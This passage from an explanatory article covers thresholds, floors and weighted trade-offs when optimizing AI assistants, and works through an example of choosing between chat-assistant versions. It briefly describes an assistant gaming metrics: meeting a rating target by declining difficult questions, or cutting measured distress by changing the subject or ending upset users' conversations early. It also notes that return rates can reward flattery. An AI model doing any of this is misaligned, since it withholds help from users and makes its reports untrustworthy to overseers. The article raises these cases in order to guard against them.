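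Thresholds also change which improvements are worth making. Suppose at least 60 of every 100 replies must get a rating of 4 or 5, and only 55 do. A team can meet the target by raising five replies from 3 to 4. Raising ten terrible replies from 1 to 3 would probably help users more, but it wouldn't bring the team closer to the target. The team could also meet the target by having the assistant decline difficult questions. Facebook's five-token rule for "significant" comments had a similar weakness.

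*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* says that hard constraints can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than penalties, but that what they guarantee depends on what they control. For example, a limit on how much text an engineer may change in a chatbot's instructions doesn't limit how much its behaviour changes. When a constraint sets a minimum for a measure, companies can reduce gaming by keeping a small weight on that measure above the minimum, so that further improvement still counts, and by checking the result with a measure the rule doesn't use.

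### Smooth trade-offs and floors out of reach

A floor of 60% worthwhile videos would reject a feed with 59.9%, even if that feed were much better in every other way. If users would barely notice the difference, the floor gives it far too much importance. A weighted sum suits gradual trade-offs like this. Tercan and Prabhu say it can also be the better choice when the measures are comparable quantities, such as amounts of money.

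A floor that no option can reach causes more serious trouble. Suppose the floor is 60% and the best attainable share is 55%. If the multiplier rises by 0.02 for each point of shortfall, it grows by at least 0.1 at every step without limit, and eventually the other measures hardly count. In one of the driving experiments, the weight on the main reward similarly fell almost to zero, and the model still didn't meet the floor on staying in the drivable area. Even the best constrained model in the table missed that floor.

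One remedy is to set the floor relative to what is possible. In a simulation, *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) required a model to close 70% of the gap in helpfulness between its starting version and a policy that always chose the highest-scoring reply. If several floors conflict, Tercan and Prabhu suggest adding them in order of importance until the next one can't be met along with the others, so that the company knows which floors it has given up.

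### A decision procedure for one assistant

Suppose a company has three measures for a chat assistant. Distress is the share of conversations that leave the user worse off emotionally, as judged by a classifier that human reviewers check. Task success is the share of users who got done what they came to do. Return is the share who come back within a week. The company could choose between new versions as follows:

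1. Put a ceiling on distress, because the managers can't agree on an exchange rate and the harm may be severe for some users. If 1% of conversations with a fixed baseline version cause distress, a new version might have to rule out a rise of 0.1 percentage points.
2. Make the test large enough for the ceiling. With one conversation per user, each group needs about 122,000 people for a harmless version to have an 80% chance of passing at a one-sided 5% significance level.
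3. Give no credit for a rise in return if task success has clearly fallen, because people may come back for flattery or reassurance.
4. Add up task success and return for the versions that pass, with a low weight on return. A weight of 0.2 means that five points of return are worth one point of task success.
5. Launch the version with the highest positive score, or keep the current version if there isn't one.

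Four new versions might have these results, in percentage points compared with the baseline, which is also the current version:

| Version | Distress (upper confidence limit) | Task success | Return | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −0.02 (+0.05) | +1.0 | +0.2 | Score 1.04 |
| B | +0.01 (+0.08) | +0.6 | +1.5 | Score 0.90 |
| C | +0.06 (+0.13) | +0.5 | +4.0 | Fails the ceiling |
| D | 0.00 (+0.07) | −0.5 | +3.0 | No credit for return; score −0.50 |

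The company launches A. It would launch B if the weight on return were above 0.31, so the managers should check whether they would defend that exchange rate. If they simply added task success and return, C would win easily. A penalty on distress would have to exceed 41 per percentage point before A overtook C, a number nobody would be likely to guess in advance.

The ceiling applies to the average across all users, so distress could rise among the heaviest users without exceeding it. If they are 5% of the total, each group has only about 6,100 of them, and the standard error for their distress rate is 0.18 points. That is too large to rule out a rise of 0.1 points, so the company would need a longer test or a wider margin for these users.

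For training, the company could use a multiplier on distress instead of a pass-or-fail reward, and reward easy qualities such as brevity only in replies that complete the task. It could leave return out of the reward, because return comes late and is the least reliable of the three measures of benefit.

Reviewers should also read a random sample of conversations with people who were upset at the start. An assistant could lower users' measured distress by changing the subject or ending those conversations early, and the classifier might score that as an improvement.
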